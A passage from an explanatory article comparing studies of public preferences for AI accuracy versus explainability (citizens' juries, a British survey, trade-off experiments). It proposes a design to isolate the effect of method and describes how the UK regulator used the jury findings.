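Nussberger and colleagues point out that their wording may also have biased answers towards accuracy. They defined a more accurate system as one that makes fewer mistakes, and "less explainable" sounds harmless compared with making more mistakes. If they had defined explainability as the chance to discover and challenge an unfair decision, more people might have chosen it.

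The same gap between ratings and trade-offs may be why doctors and the public seem to disagree. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself. Nobody asked the physicians to accept less accurate diagnoses in return, so the survey doesn't show that they would have voted differently from the jurors.

### Why the answers differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect an answer.

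| | Citizens' juries | British survey | Trade-off experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2022, repeated in 2024 | 2019 and 2021 |
| People | 36 selected volunteers | 4,010, then 3,513, from random panels | 112 and 1,344 from online platforms |
| Subject | Four specific decisions | AI decisions in general | Five specific decisions |
| Options | Three AI systems | Three statements about AI and one in favour of humans | A slider between two extremes |
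| Cost of explanation | 20 more errors per 100 decisions | Unspecified | Up to all accuracy |
| Information | Five days of evidence and discussion | A definition of AI and two sentences on the trade-off | Definitions and comprehension checks |

The options offered probably explain much of the difference between the results. Neither the jurors nor the people in the experiments could choose a human decision-maker, which was the most popular answer in the survey. Answers to Quinnipiac University's question about medical scans suggest that people find the human option attractive even when they know it may be less accurate. If the jurors could have chosen a doctor who was 85% accurate, System C might have won by a smaller margin.

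The subject also affects whether people prefer accuracy or explanation. A survey respondent who pictures a refused loan may want an explanation, while one who pictures a tumour may want the right answer. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, published by Hunsicker, König and Langer in October 2025, provides good evidence for this from an online experiment with 468 people, which involved no deliberation. Participants took the role of someone choosing a system for an organisation, and they favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law.

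The jurors' distinction between medicine and other uses therefore doesn't seem to depend on five days of discussion or a particular set of witnesses. Hunsicker and colleagues also described performance to some people as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate. The wording made no difference to their choices, which is mildly reassuring about the other studies. But an error rate is abstract, and reading one isn't the same as imagining yourself as the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

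The survey's lack of numbers could also push people towards explanation. "Less accurate" might mean one extra mistake in a thousand decisions, which many people would accept, whereas the jurors knew that full explanations would mean five times as many mistakes. The slider could push people towards accuracy, because a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are.

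Information and discussion may have mattered as well. At the end of the week, none of the 36 jurors thought AI should give explanations in all contexts, whereas 22% of survey respondents said it always should. If each juror had independently had a 22% chance of holding that view, the probability that none of them would hold it is about 1 in 8,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The jurors could have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, or the four specific examples could have shown them that one rule wouldn't fit every case. The jury results don't distinguish these possibilities, because jurors voted on each situation only after discussing it.

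The year of the study is a less convincing explanation. The experiments found much the same preference for accuracy in 2019 and 2021, and the survey found much the same pattern in 2022 and 2024, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. Nationality can't explain why British jurors and British survey respondents gave different answers, and the British and American ratings in the experiments were almost identical.

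None of these studies changed only the method, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from using a jury rather than a survey.

### How to isolate the method

An experiment that isolated the effect of the method would keep the people, situations, options and numbers the same:

1. Researchers recruit a probability sample of people who agree to take part in any version of the study, including one that lasts five days.
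2. Everyone privately chooses between the three systems in all four situations.
3. Chance assigns each person to one of four conditions: no further information, a written briefing, the same briefing with an interviewer who answers questions, or the same briefing in a citizens' jury with witnesses.
4. Everyone privately makes the same choices again. They also answer a comprehension check, such as how many more of 1,000 patients would get a wrong diagnosis from System A than from System C. The answer is 200.
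5. Researchers try to get final answers from everyone they assigned, including people who dropped out. Otherwise, those who stayed for five days might differ from those who answered a short survey.

Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the information. Comparing the written briefing with the interview would show what an interviewer adds, and comparing the briefing with the jury would show the combined effect of discussion and witnesses.

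The juries would make this expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two conditions, researchers need about 174 independent people in each. If the correlation between answers within a jury (ρ) were 0.05, they would need about 322 jurors, or 18 juries of 18 people. Paying the jurors £525 each would cost about £170,000, before any spending on witnesses, venues or staff.

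A cheaper survey experiment could test the wording first by randomly giving people one of four versions of the British question. The versions would ask about AI in general or about stroke diagnosis, with or without the option of a human decision-maker. With 400 people per version, a difference of about seven percentage points between two versions would be statistically significant. If most people who would have chosen the human option chose accuracy when that option was removed, the survey and the juries would disagree much less than they seem to.

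### How the regulator used the juries

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute needed the public's views for guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected. At three meetings in March 2019, they discussed the juries' findings with data scientists, executives, lawyers and data protection officers. These participants generally considered the jurors' expectations modest and achievable, especially in healthcare.

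The main lesson of the research, according to the interim report, was the importance of context. The report lists factors that could affect what kind of explanation people need, including how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the facts behind it and how much room there is for bias. Several closely match the reasons the jurors gave. The regulator planned to turn these factors into a list of explanation types, so that a hospital and a recruiter could explain their decisions differently. Under the guidance that followed, according to van der Veer and colleagues, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context and think about the effects on individuals and society.

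This was a sensible use of 36 people's views, because the regulator relied on their reasons and on the contrast between situations, and didn't need to know whether national support for System C was 71% or 94%. Van der Veer and colleagues go further, arguing against a law that would always entitle people to an explanation. The juries support the view that a single rule would fit some decisions badly, but they are weak evidence for taking a right away from everyone, including the patients who would get the wrong diagnosis.

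The organisers didn't ask the juries what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when people should get it. The regulator suggested that jurors who chose System C might still want other information, such as how someone had checked that the system was safe.
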